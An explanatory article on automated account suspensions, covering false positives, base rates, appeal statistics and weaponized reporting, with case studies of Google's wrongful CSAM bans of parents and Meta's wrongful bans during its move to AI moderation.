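# Automated account suspensions, false positives and weaponized abuse reporting

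## How automated suspension works and why it makes mistakes

Automated account suspension means letting software decide when to block the use of an online account, a domain name or a credential (a password, key or certificate that proves who someone is). The block may last minutes or forever. Social networks, email providers, web hosts and domain sellers all do it, mainly because they have far more accounts than their staff could check. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in December that it had worked with law enforcement to remove more than 1.8 million accounts suspected of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) in three months, or roughly 20,000 a day. The company also polices many other offenses.

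Services sometimes suspend people who have broken no rule, as Google did with parents who had photographed a sick child for a doctor. Outsiders can also provoke a suspension on purpose, as when a group coordinates false complaints against an activist it wants to silence. Much of the reason for both is arithmetic, and the rest is in the steps between a first suspicion and a blocked account.

### From signal to appeal

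A suspension begins with a signal. It may come from a classifier, a model that estimates whether a photo, message or whole account breaks a rule, even if the model has never seen the material before. It may come from an activity monitor, which tracks behavior such as a burst of messages to strangers or a server suddenly sending far more traffic than usual. Or it may be an abuse report, in which a user, company or authority asks the service to act against someone.

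Services also compare new uploads with material they have already banned, and near matches are a source of error. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading health post, a screenshot of that post, and a third image that looks almost identical but has two small word changes that make the headline true. People easily notice the difference, but software that treats near matches as copies removes the true headline along with the false one.

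The signal becomes a score, and a separate step turns the score into a decision. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, for example, and other software determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The score at which the software acts is the threshold. A company can change the threshold without retraining the model, so two services with the same model can suspend very different numbers of people.

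The threshold for suspending an account is often a number of violations. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes Meta's system. A violation may add a strike to the account, the strike lasts a year, and penalties grow as strikes accumulate. Meta disables an account that reaches a set number of standard strikes or a separate number of severe ones. It can also disable an account immediately for a single grave violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. Counting strikes gives some protection against one-off mistakes but much less against systematic ones. A classifier that misreads a certain kind of post will tend to misread it every time, so someone who often posts such things could accumulate strikes without breaking a rule.

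Meta removes millions of posts and accounts every day, most of them automatically, according to its page *How technology detects violations*. Human reviewers get a selection, which Meta ranks by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A user's report does not guarantee human review, because software handles the report if it can analyze the content. When users report an account as a whole, Meta considers its name, profile picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts, so a wrongful strike that nobody reversed can count against the account again.

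The action that follows can be a warning, the loss of a feature, a temporary block or a permanent ban. Its scope also varies. A player banned from a game loses access to that game, but someone who loses their main email account can also be locked out of every other service that sends login codes there. The company then notifies the user, ideally with a reason, and the user may appeal, but both steps can fail. The Oversight Board received more than 750 comments on its case, and many commenters wrote that Meta had never explained the ban, that they could not appeal, or that software seemed to have decided the appeal as well. People with a grievance are the most likely to write, so the comments are poor evidence of how often these failures happen.

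### Base rates and precision

When violations are rare, even a very good detector can be wrong about most of what it flags. A false positive is a legitimate account, item or request that a system treats as a violation. The base rate is the share of all accounts or items that are violations, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations.

A hypothetical service has 100 million accounts, of which 1 in 10,000 is abusive. Its detector catches 99% of the abusive accounts and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand.

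| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Innocent | 99,990 | 99,890,010 | 99,990,000 |

Precision is 9,900 divided by 109,890, or about 9%. Ten of every eleven people whom the detector flags have done nothing wrong.

Most of the flagged accounts are innocent because abuse is rare, not because the detector is faulty. There are 9,999 innocent accounts for each abusive one, so even a tiny error rate on innocent accounts produces more false flags than correct ones, although the detector catches nearly all the abusive accounts. If 1 account in 100 were abusive, the same detector would flag 990,000 abusive accounts and 99,000 innocent ones, a precision of 91%. To reach 90% at the original base rate, it would have to flag only about one innocent account in 91,000. A tool that works well against spam, which is common, can therefore do badly against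 a rare crime.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, doesn't show how often a system blocks the wrong person. The detector above is right about 99.9% of accounts, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.99%. Large platforms publish similarly uninformative accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had an accuracy that rounds to 100.00%, but a recall (the share of real violations that a system catches) of 52%. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9%, a precision of 86% and a recall of 0.15%. A recall that low may reflect an odd method of counting, and the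 paper found problems with the reporting of all eight platforms it examined.

A second check can greatly improve precision if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds that an account is abusive by 990 (0.99 divided by 0.001), raising them from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 10. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise them to 98 to 1, for a precision of 99%. A reviewer is not an independent test if they look at the same photo under the same rule and can already see the software's verdict.

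### Precision in practice

Meta now publishes a precision figure for its moderation as a whole. Meta's *Precision* describes how reviewers label samples of the content the company acted on as violating or not, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at the end of the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means about one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one to two of every ten actions in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. All of these figures are for pieces of content. The error rate for account bans could be quite different, because a ban may rest on several pieces of content or on none.

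The company has also described its mistakes in a way that makes them look much rarer. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produce on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company removed less than 1% of all content, so if about a tenth of removals are wrong, wrongful removals make up less than 0.1% of all content. The smaller number is the chance that Meta will remove a random post by mistake, but someone whose post has been removed needs the precision, which is the share of removals that are correct.

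Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when platforms review billions of posts. For every 100 billion posts, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals. Meta's *False Positive Volume* adds that the number of false positives can rise while precision stays flat, because the company acts on more content. The number can also jump suddenly, as it did when a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives in the last quarter of 2025. Among 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts, each percentage point of error would mean 18,000 accounts wrongly linked to blackmail.

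### Where to set the threshold

A service can always buy higher precision by acting only on the highest scores, at the price of missing more abuse. How far it should go depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an account is abusive, C_wrong the cost of a wrongful suspension and C_missed the cost of missed abuse. Suspending the account has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, since the harm arises only if the account is innocent. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Suspension is the cheaper choice when

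p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If suspending an innocent person and missing abuse are equally bad, the service should suspend an account when the probability of abuse is above 50%. If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as letting a spammer continue, the threshold is 90%. If missing the abuse is 99 times as bad as suspending an innocent person, the threshold is 1%, and the service should suspend even some accounts that are almost certainly innocent.

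Suspending every flagged account can be reasonable even when most of them are innocent. In the worked example, the detector flags 10.1 innocent accounts for each abusive one, so suspending them all prevents more harm than it causes if missing an abusive account is more than 10.1 times as harmful as suspending an innocent one. Many people would readily accept that trade to stop the sexual abuse of a child, because the harm to the child is permanent and a company can restore an account.

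Meta raised its thresholds in January 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that the company's filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and that it would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. He also said the filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States then fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. A higher threshold should reduce mistakes, but this figure does not measure how much more abuse got through.

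The rule depends on accurate estimates, and C_wrong is easy to misjudge. Most of the harm from a wrongful suspension falls on the person who loses the account, while regulators and newspapers press the company about the abuse it missed. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set the threshold too low for the offenses that attract the most outrage. C_wrong also grows with the scope of the suspension and depends heavily on the appeal process. The possibility of restoring an account supports a low threshold only if the company actually restores wrongly suspended accounts quickly.

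A service can also take actions short of a full ban. Each action does a different amount of harm to an innocent person, so each needs its own threshold. A 9% chance of serious abuse may well be enough to justify immediately hiding a photo and sending it to a trained reviewer, but far too low to justify deleting fifteen years of email. The Oversight Board criticized Meta because, for violations grave enough to bypass the strike system, the company had no option between letting strikes accumulate and a permanent ban. The Board suggested that a long but temporary suspension would sometimes be more proportionate.

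### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate, which is the share of appeals that reverse the original decision, doesn't measure how often a service is wrong. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million decisions that users in Europe appealed directly to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, which pushes the overturn rate above the error rate. But many people with a good case never appeal either, and no statistic includes their cases.

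At TikTok, the share of complaints that succeed is much higher than the share of all moderation actions that are reversed. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the complaints that platforms reported for the second half of 2025. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints and reversed its decision at least in part in 46.2% of them, or about 7.1 million. Over the same months, TikTok reported 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative, according to Trujillo and colleagues, but logged only 169 million in the EU's public database. Reversals therefore amount to between 2.8% and 4.2% of actions, depending on which total is used. The true error rate could be higher than either percentage of actions, because nobody knows how many of the people who didn't complain had valid grounds to.

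Overturn rates also differ widely between services, from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN in Maynard's data. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, or it may be stricter about granting appeals. The overturn rate alone doesn't show which, and a company can lower its rate immediately by rejecting more appeals.

Successful appeals establish a minimum number of wrongful removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three researchers at Meta, argues that if every reversal is an admission that the original removal was wrong on the same evidence and under the same rules, there are at least as many wrongful removals as reversals, whoever chose to appeal. Suppose a platform promises an error rate of at most 3%, removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so the platform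 has missed its target. Some reversals may be acts of goodwill or follow from new evidence, but the platform has still missed its target unless these make up more than 36.2% of reversals. Wrongful removals that nobody appeals can only raise the true total, so the minimum still holds.

The method requires the reversals and the removals to come from the same set of decisions, which can't be confirmed from TikTok's figures. The company put the precision of its automated moderation at 97.6%, which implies that 2.4% of its actions were wrong, fewer than the reversals alone suggest. The precision figure could be too high, but Agarwal and colleagues advise suspecting mismatched records first. That is the safer reading here because two official totals differ by 90 million actions.

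Reviewers can also repeat the first mistake. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the second review shares the platform's policy, training and tools with the first. If reviewers at every stage misread a rule in the same way, the appeal fails, the internal audit finds nothing wrong, and published precision rises while reversals fall. An outside reviewer can avoid some of these shared errors if it can get the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between EU users and platforms, received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but the platforms supplied the relevant content so rarely that it could review fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Across all types of dispute, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine. It also ruled for the user by default in more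 than 7,000 cases where the platform sent nothing, and including those would raise the overturn rate to 88%.

### Locking someone out with wrong passwords

The errors described so far were unintentional, but a stranger can also deliberately turn an account's protections against its owner. The simplest example is the login lockout. Many services lock an account after several wrong passwords in a row, to stop an attacker from guessing the right one. Anyone who knows the username can therefore keep the owner out by typing wrong passwords on purpose.

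MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a public catalog of attack patterns, classes deliberately locking someone out of their account as a denial of service, an attack that blocks legitimate use of a system without necessarily breaking into it. It rates the likelihood of attack as high. MITRE also lists the underlying design flaw, an overly restrictive lockout, in its catalog of software weaknesses. The attacker exploits no bug, because the lock works as its designers intended. Failed logins are evidence that someone is guessing the password, but the lock shuts out the account's owner.

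Services cannot simply drop the limit on failed login attempts, because current guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, require one. An earlier edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* acknowledged that an attacker or "a persistent claimant with poor typing skills" could trigger the lock. It therefore required passwords strong enough that the lock could tolerate a modest number of errors and still engage before a guess had a real chance of success. The American Registry for Internet Numbers (ARIN), which allocates internet addresses, published a user's suggestion for a more generous limit. ARIN locked accounts after five failures, which the user said allowed a "fairly trivial denial of service attack". The user proposed moving closer to NIST's upper limit of 100 attempts and adding puzzles that bots fail, or waits that lengthen with each error.

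The other common defense is to let the lock expire. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces a NIST security requirement, notes that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because of the potential for denial of service. OWASP's *WSTG*, a widely used guide to testing web security, suggests 5 to 30 minutes as a possible compromise. It describes unlocking by an administrator as the most secure method, but one that can cause users and staff a lot of trouble. Expiry makes the attack more work but doesn't prevent it. With a limit of five attempts and a half-hour lock, 240 wrong guesses a day are enough to keep the owner out all day, and a script can send them in seconds of work. Even a single lock can do real damage if the attacker times it well, for example in the last minutes of an auction.

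Abuse reports have the same weakness, and the penalty lasts longer. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (Laufer and Grupen, 2022) uses the term "weaponizing reports" for false reports that aim to harm a private person. Its extreme case is swatting, in which a caller invents a serious crime so that armed police will confront the victim. The paper also studies 5,164 call records from a US government hotline on crimes by immigrants, which opponents had flooded with spam. Much of the spam was easy to spot, such as music, silence and stories about UFOs. Writing when GPT-3 was current, Laufer and Grupen warned that language models could produce large numbers of false reports that resemble true ones.

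False reports can be plausibly worded, and a service that counts reports also has to know whether they are independent. Suppose that a person is ten times as likely to report an abusive account as an innocent one, and that 1 account in 10,000 is abusive. Five reports from five unconnected people raise the probability of abuse to about 91%, enough to justify suspension even if a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as missed abuse. If one person sent all five from different accounts, the service still receives five reports, but they are no stronger evidence than a single report, and the probability is about 0.1%.

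## Google accounts disabled over parents' medical photos

In February 2021, Google disabled the accounts of two fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, after each photographed his young son's genitals for a doctor. Google reported both men as possible child abusers. The police investigated and cleared them, but the company refused to restore either account. Kashmir Hill reported the cases in The New York Times in August 2022, identifying the men only as Mark and Cassio.

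### From a doctor's request to a police investigation

Mark, the San Francisco father, noticed one Friday night that his toddler's groin was swollen and painful. He took photos with his Android phone to track the swelling, and his wife booked an emergency appointment for the next morning. It was held by video because of the pandemic, and a nurse asked for photos in advance. According to Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents' Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*, Mark's wife texted the pictures from his phone to her own and uploaded them to the health provider's messaging system. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

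TechSpot reported that Mark's phone had apparently also backed up the photos to Google Photos. Two days after taking them, he got a notice that Google had disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. The notice linked to a list of possible reasons that included child sexual abuse. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* recounts that he asked for a review and explained his son's condition, but Google turned him down.

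Mark did not know that Google had also reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States and forwards them to the police. Within a week of the photos, San Francisco police had searched his data. Their warrants covered his internet searches, location history, messages, and every document, photo and video he had stored with Google. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred".

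Mark learned all this in December 2021, when copies of the warrants came in the mail. He asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent. Mark said the investigator replied, "You have to talk to Google," according to Hill's article, which Techdirt's *Horrifying* quotes. Mark appealed again and enclosed the police report, but Google refused again and later permanently deleted the account. He looked into suing but decided it wasn't worth the $7,000.

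In Houston, a pediatrician asked Cassio for photos of his son's infection. Cassio's Android phone backed up the pictures automatically, and he also sent them to his wife through Google's chat service, Hangouts. Google disabled the account he had used for ten years while he was buying a house. A support agent told him that sending the photos through Hangouts had broken the service's terms. When a detective called him in, he brought his messages with the pediatrician, and the police quickly cleared him. He didn't get his account back either. The fullest retelling of Hill's reporting comes from Neal Davis Law Firm, a Texas practice that advertises for clients accused of sex crimes.

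Google accused the two men within a day of each other. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said this could be a coincidence or could have been caused by a fault in the software or the human review at that time.

### Known images and new images

Google uses two methods to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which Jasper (2022) described on the company's behalf in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*. In hash matching, a program turns each image into a short digital signature, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of images people have already confirmed as CSAM. Google gets these hashes from NCMEC, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and others, and its staff check each one before adding it. A match means the new image is identical or very similar to a known one. The program does not work out what the picture shows, because a person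 has already done that for the known image. About 90% of the imagery Google reports matches known material.

Hash matching can't detect new images, so Google checks those with a classifier that looks for patterns typical of confirmed CSAM. Jasper wrote that Google had designed its systems to recognize harmless pictures, such as a child playing in the bath, and not flag them. Techdirt attributes the flag on Mark's photos to Google's AI detector. Gizmodo and TechSpot mention PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool, but Techdirt's explanation is much more plausible because Mark had just taken the photos, and no database of known images would have contained them.

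A service that relied on hash matching alone would almost certainly not have flagged either father's photos. It would also miss images of ongoing abuse, since most known images are old. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a report on images taken in an elementary school classroom, some of them new to the company, that led to the identification and protection of two children. Stratechery's *Rights, Laws, and Google* cites NCMEC's figure that it alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. The newsletter adds that Mark's and Cassio's sons were two of them, so the figure includes false positives even though it also shows the benefit of looking for new images.

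### Why human review failed

Hill saw Mark's photos and called the decision to flag them understandable, since they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. The nurse's request, the appointment and the diagnosis made the photos innocent, but none of that was in the image. An image's hash doesn't depend on who took it or why. A classifier given only the image would likewise assign identical photos the same score, whether a worried parent or an abuser took them. Better image recognition can't fix this, though it might help with pictures that show signs of illness.

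Mark, who had worked as a software engineer on similar detection tools, assumed that a human moderator would clear everything up. But Google's reviewers were looking at the same picture as the software. PetaPixel's *Google Flags Photos of Father's Sick Son as Child Abuse, Informs Police* (2022) describes their task as confirming that flagged photos met the federal definition of CSAM. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, later said that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness. Pediatricians train the reviewers to look for such signs, but according to TechSpot, Google does not consult medical experts on cases like this. Swelling may be hard to recognize in a close-up of a child whom the reviewer has never seen, and the child's doctor could easily have explained it.

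Lilley also cited a video that a further review of Mark's account had found. It was from six months earlier and showed a child lying in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember it but guessed that he had filmed his wife and son one beautiful morning.

The video is weak evidence, because anyone who searches a large family collection for something suspicious will probably find it. Suppose a reviewer who already suspects a father would find one in 5,000 innocent family pictures troubling. A collection of 20,000 would then contain about four such pictures on average, with a 98% chance of at least one. To judge how much the video should count against Mark, Google would need to know how often its reviewers find something similar in innocent parents' accounts.

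The police also had Mark's whole account, and they reached the opposite conclusion. They were deciding whether he had committed a crime, and a company can ban legal content. In these cases, though, Google said it follows US law in defining CSAM. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these crimes, told Hill that the legal definition can be complicated but that medical images like these fall outside it.

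Google's legal duties don't explain the refusal either. US law requires companies to report apparent CSAM they find, which explains the report to NCMEC but not keeping Mark out after the police had cleared him. Techdirt argues that the press attacks technology companies for any abuse they miss, so it is safer for them to keep an innocent man out than to let a guilty one back in. Techdirt has no inside evidence for this, but one would expect it from a company that suffers little from a wrongful suspension. Stratechery sees real arguments on both sides about scanning photos, but calls Google "unquestionably wrong" for not restoring the accounts. That seems right, because by the second appeal Google had the result of an investigation far more thorough than its own.

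### How losing the account hampered the appeal

Mark lost his email, his contacts and more than a decade of data, including photos and videos of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because his mobile service was Google Fi, which depends on a Google account. Other websites sent security codes to his old number or email address, so he couldn't sign in to them either. He compared his reliance on Google to a basket that is more likely to break the more eggs it holds.

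The suspension also made it much harder for Mark to prove his innocence. The investigator had tried to contact him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked, so for months he did not know that the best evidence in his favor was in a police file. He also could not answer the point about the video because he no longer had access to it.

A detective reached Cassio more easily, by phone, and Cassio still had his messages with the pediatrician to show the police. In both cases, Google could have reduced the damage by blocking photo uploads and sharing during its review without cutting off phone service or incoming email. If it was worried that evidence would be destroyed, it could have kept a copy.

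### What Google changed

In October 2022, two months after Hill's first article, Jasper announced that Google would give more detailed reasons for suspensions and let people who appealed submit documents from the police or independent professionals. Hill wrote about the subject again in December 2022, after The New York Times had brought several apparent mistakes to Google's attention. In one case, a mother in Colorado waited four months to recover her account and got it back only after the newspaper contacted Google. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* points out that by Google's own rules her data should have been deleted by then.

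Hill later confirmed to Pixel Envy that neither father had recovered his account, but said that one had retrieved some of the data Google had given the police.

Google now states on its help page that people review all newly identified CSAM before it acts. It may also issue a warning or restrict particular products instead of disabling the whole account. Either step would have spared Mark a lot of trouble. The right to appeal remains narrow, since Google reviews an appeal at most twice and closes any further ones. Mark also had two reviews and supplied a police report for the second, so an appeal today would help someone like him only if reviewers now give such documents more weight.

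### How often the reports are wrong

Google filed more than 600,000 CSAM reports in 2021 and disabled over 270,000 accounts, according to PetaPixel. In the first half of 2022, according to Jasper, it filed over a million reports and suspended about 270,000 accounts, twice as many suspensions per month as in 2021. As of November 2025, Google's transparency report listed 599,046 reports and 360,375 accounts, though the account total includes some that were only restricted. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) gives a recent figure of 53,000 reports in 30 days. Automated detection found 99.57% of the content that Google reported in the second half of 2025.

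Jasper called Google's false positive rate "incredibly low" but gave no number. She said it was low because Google starts from confirmed CSAM and looks for identical or similar material. That is a good reason to trust hash matches, but the fathers' photos were new images, which make up only about a tenth of what Google reports. Because violations are rare, even a tiny false positive rate across billions of photos can still produce more wrong flags than right ones.

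Some outside evidence comes from the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which collects figures from companies that scan private messages in the EU. EFF also cites an earlier check by LinkedIn. Germany's interior ministry (BMI), federal criminal police (BKA) and government commissioner on child sexual abuse (UBSKM) jointly published German figures in *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025).

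| What somebody checked | Period | Share confirmed | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's hash matches, EU messaging | 2024 | 99.5% (1,824 of 1,834) | Google's reviewers |
| New images and grooming flagged by Yubo, a social app | 2024 | 87% | Yubo's moderators |
| LinkedIn accounts reported over hash matches | Second half of 2021 | 41% (31 of 75) | Manual review |
| NCMEC reports to Germany, all companies | 2024 | 52% (106,353 of 205,728) | German police |

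Google's figure covers only hash matching and measures how often the company's reviewers agreed with its software. They did agree in Mark's case, so a statistic compiled this way would count his photos as a correct detection. Google gave the Commission no separate error figure for its classifier. The closest available figure is Yubo's, which suggests that new material is much harder to identify correctly, although a small social app may have a much weaker detector than Google. LinkedIn's result shows that even hash matching can have a high error rate, but it rests on only 75 accounts, and EFF does not explain what the other 44 files were.

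The Commission's data on appeals give a rough minimum for Google's error rate. In 2023 Google reported 635 accounts for sending CSAM through EU messaging services, received 297 appeals against suspensions and reinstated 10 accounts. In 2024 it reported 503 accounts, received 216 appeals and reinstated 19. If the appeals came from the reported accounts, and each reinstatement corrected a mistake, at least 1.6% of the suspensions were wrong in 2023 and 3.8% in 2024. The numbers are small, and some appeals may concern suspensions from earlier years. The 2023 percentage is slightly higher than the error rate Google gave for its hash matching that year (1.1%), and the 2024 percentage is more than seven times the rate it gave for that year (0.5%).

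The German figures cover far more reports, and the share has hardly changed. A paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, lists 89,336 criminally relevant reports for 2023, again about half of the total. The other half, roughly, described nothing criminal under German law. This does not mean that half of the people reported were innocent, because German law differs from the US law under which companies report, and several reports can concern one person. According to the Commission, Sweden raised both problems with its own numbers. The figures also cover every company that reports to NCMEC, so they are weak evidence about Google in particular.

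The German figures could also miss cases like Mark's. If an officer has only the image to judge by, a medical photo may look criminally relevant until somebody talks to the family. The share of reported people who have done something wrong could therefore be higher or lower than 52%.

No public data show what share of Google's suspensions over new images were mistaken. As an illustration, if a tenth of the 270,000 suspensions in the first half of 2022 rested on new images, and reviewers were wrong about 1% of those, 270 people would have been wrongly suspended in six months. Jon Callas, a technologist at EFF, told Hill that there could be "tens, hundreds, thousands more" cases, and that most victims would probably keep quiet because of the nature of the accusation.

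### Illegal images and an innocent uploader

Google also suspended an app developer, Mark Russo, over images that really were illegal. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Russo had uploaded an AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. Academic papers had cited the dataset, and an academic file-sharing site distributed it. Russo reported the dataset to a child safety organization, which eventually led to its removal, but he remained locked out of his accounts for months and called the effect "devastating".

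Google's notice correctly said that his account contained content involving the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, but Google mistakenly treated him as someone who had knowingly stored it. A hash match is excellent evidence of what a file contains but much weaker evidence that its owner knew. As Stratechery recounts, the Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber*, the 1982 case on which much of US law in this area rests, that criminal responsibility requires some such knowledge by the defendant.

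Russo's case may be unusual, but people often share illegal images without sexual intent. EFF cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company reported over CSAM. In 75% of them, the users had shared the images without malice, for reasons such as outrage or bad humor. Sharing the images still hurts the child in the picture, so Facebook had good reason to remove them and warn the users, but not to treat all 150 as likely abusers. Error rates like those in the Commission's report don't measure users' intent, because they count a match as correct once a reviewer confirms the image.

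A more accurate image detector would not have helped Russo. Google would have had to look at how the images reached his account. The evidence for that was unusually good because they came in a public dataset that other people could download and check. Google could have removed the files, reported the dataset to NCMEC and asked Russo where he got it, without suspending him. The long suspension also gives other developers who find such images in a dataset a reason to delete their copy without reporting it, which would leave the dataset online.

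## Meta's account bans under AI review, 2025 to 2026

Meta's mistakes came to light in waves rather than a few at a time, as Google's had. In 2025 many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them over child sexual exploitation. In 2026 the company began handing much of its human reviewers' work to AI, which it says makes fewer mistakes.

### The bans of 2025

In June 2025, a fault in Meta's moderation software suspended Facebook groups and accounts around the world, including some that had broken no rules, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group and Account Bans Worldwide* (2025). TechRound reported that Meta admitted wrongly removing groups but denied any bigger problem with bans.

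Individual users also lost accounts over alleged child exploitation. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025) puts their number in the thousands, but the summary is AI-generated and gives no exact count. Some users also lost access to WhatsApp, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1219*.

Meta had recently announced that it had removed 600,000 accounts linked to predatory behavior. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta wrongly treated 6,000 accounts as a danger to children. Charles Fossett-Lee, who runs a Santa Barbara gym for children aged three months to 15 years, told the broadcaster ABC7 that Meta had taken down the gym's Facebook and Instagram pages along with his personal account.

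A BBC report excerpted on Slashdot described another man's case. A human moderator apparently double-checked his ban in June and upheld it. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologized by email, saying he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook too. He regained access to Facebook two days later, but not to Instagram.

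The second ban suggests that Meta had reversed the first without correcting its cause. A restored account may soon be banned again if a classifier still gives it the same score or an internal record still lists its owner as an offender. The man could do little to help the human moderator reach the right decision, because Meta never told him, or anyone else in the BBC's examples, which post had broken the rules.

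These bans came before Meta's large-scale shift to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, but the company was already using some. In May, an NPR report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2025) quoted Meta as seeing LLMs perform "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". Meta was also using them to screen out posts it was highly confident broke no rule, so that reviewers could focus on the rest.

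### Language models take over from reviewers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years", wherever the AI consistently did better than existing methods. It would also rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that Meta was building the new tools on large language models.

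Older classifiers perform poorly on satire and changing slang, which LLMs should handle better because they can take in more context. Meta said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of about 80 languages. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught.

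Meta promised that people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists the final decision on those appeals as a task for its human experts.

By June 2026, LLMs had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026) cites these figures from the Financial Times in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarizes the same reporting but says LLMs had taken over that half in 2025. If so, much of the change came before the announcement. The Financial Times also reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the reason for the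 change.

Human reviewers already saw only a selection of cases, so the half of review requests that LLMs are taking over are cases that Meta until recently thought worth a person's time.

### Camille Hanson and Athenia Rodney

One night in March 2026, Camille Hanson woke to a notice that Meta had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband use them to run an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers. Meta cited a breach of its rules on fraud and deception. The New York Times reported her case in July, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells it.

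Meta never said which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. That made the charge very hard to answer. Hanson could say she was an English teacher, but if Meta's software had misread an advertisement or a price, she could not know which one to explain.

She appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal a week later. "All your information will be permanently deleted," Meta wrote, and she could not ask for another review. Constantin calls the appeal automated, but Meta says people make the final decision on such appeals. A person could have reviewed the case within a week, so the timing doesn't show which account is right. As EU residents, the Hansons could also challenge the decision outside Meta's own appeals process.

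A later case is harder to reconcile with Meta's promise. In September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts, one of them for her dog. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and barred her from appealing again. The only reason it gave her was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". A person could have rejected the appeal that quickly, but probably not after seriously reviewing twenty years of posts.

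Athenia Rodney had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years when Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts, and she said her content was family friendly. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened.

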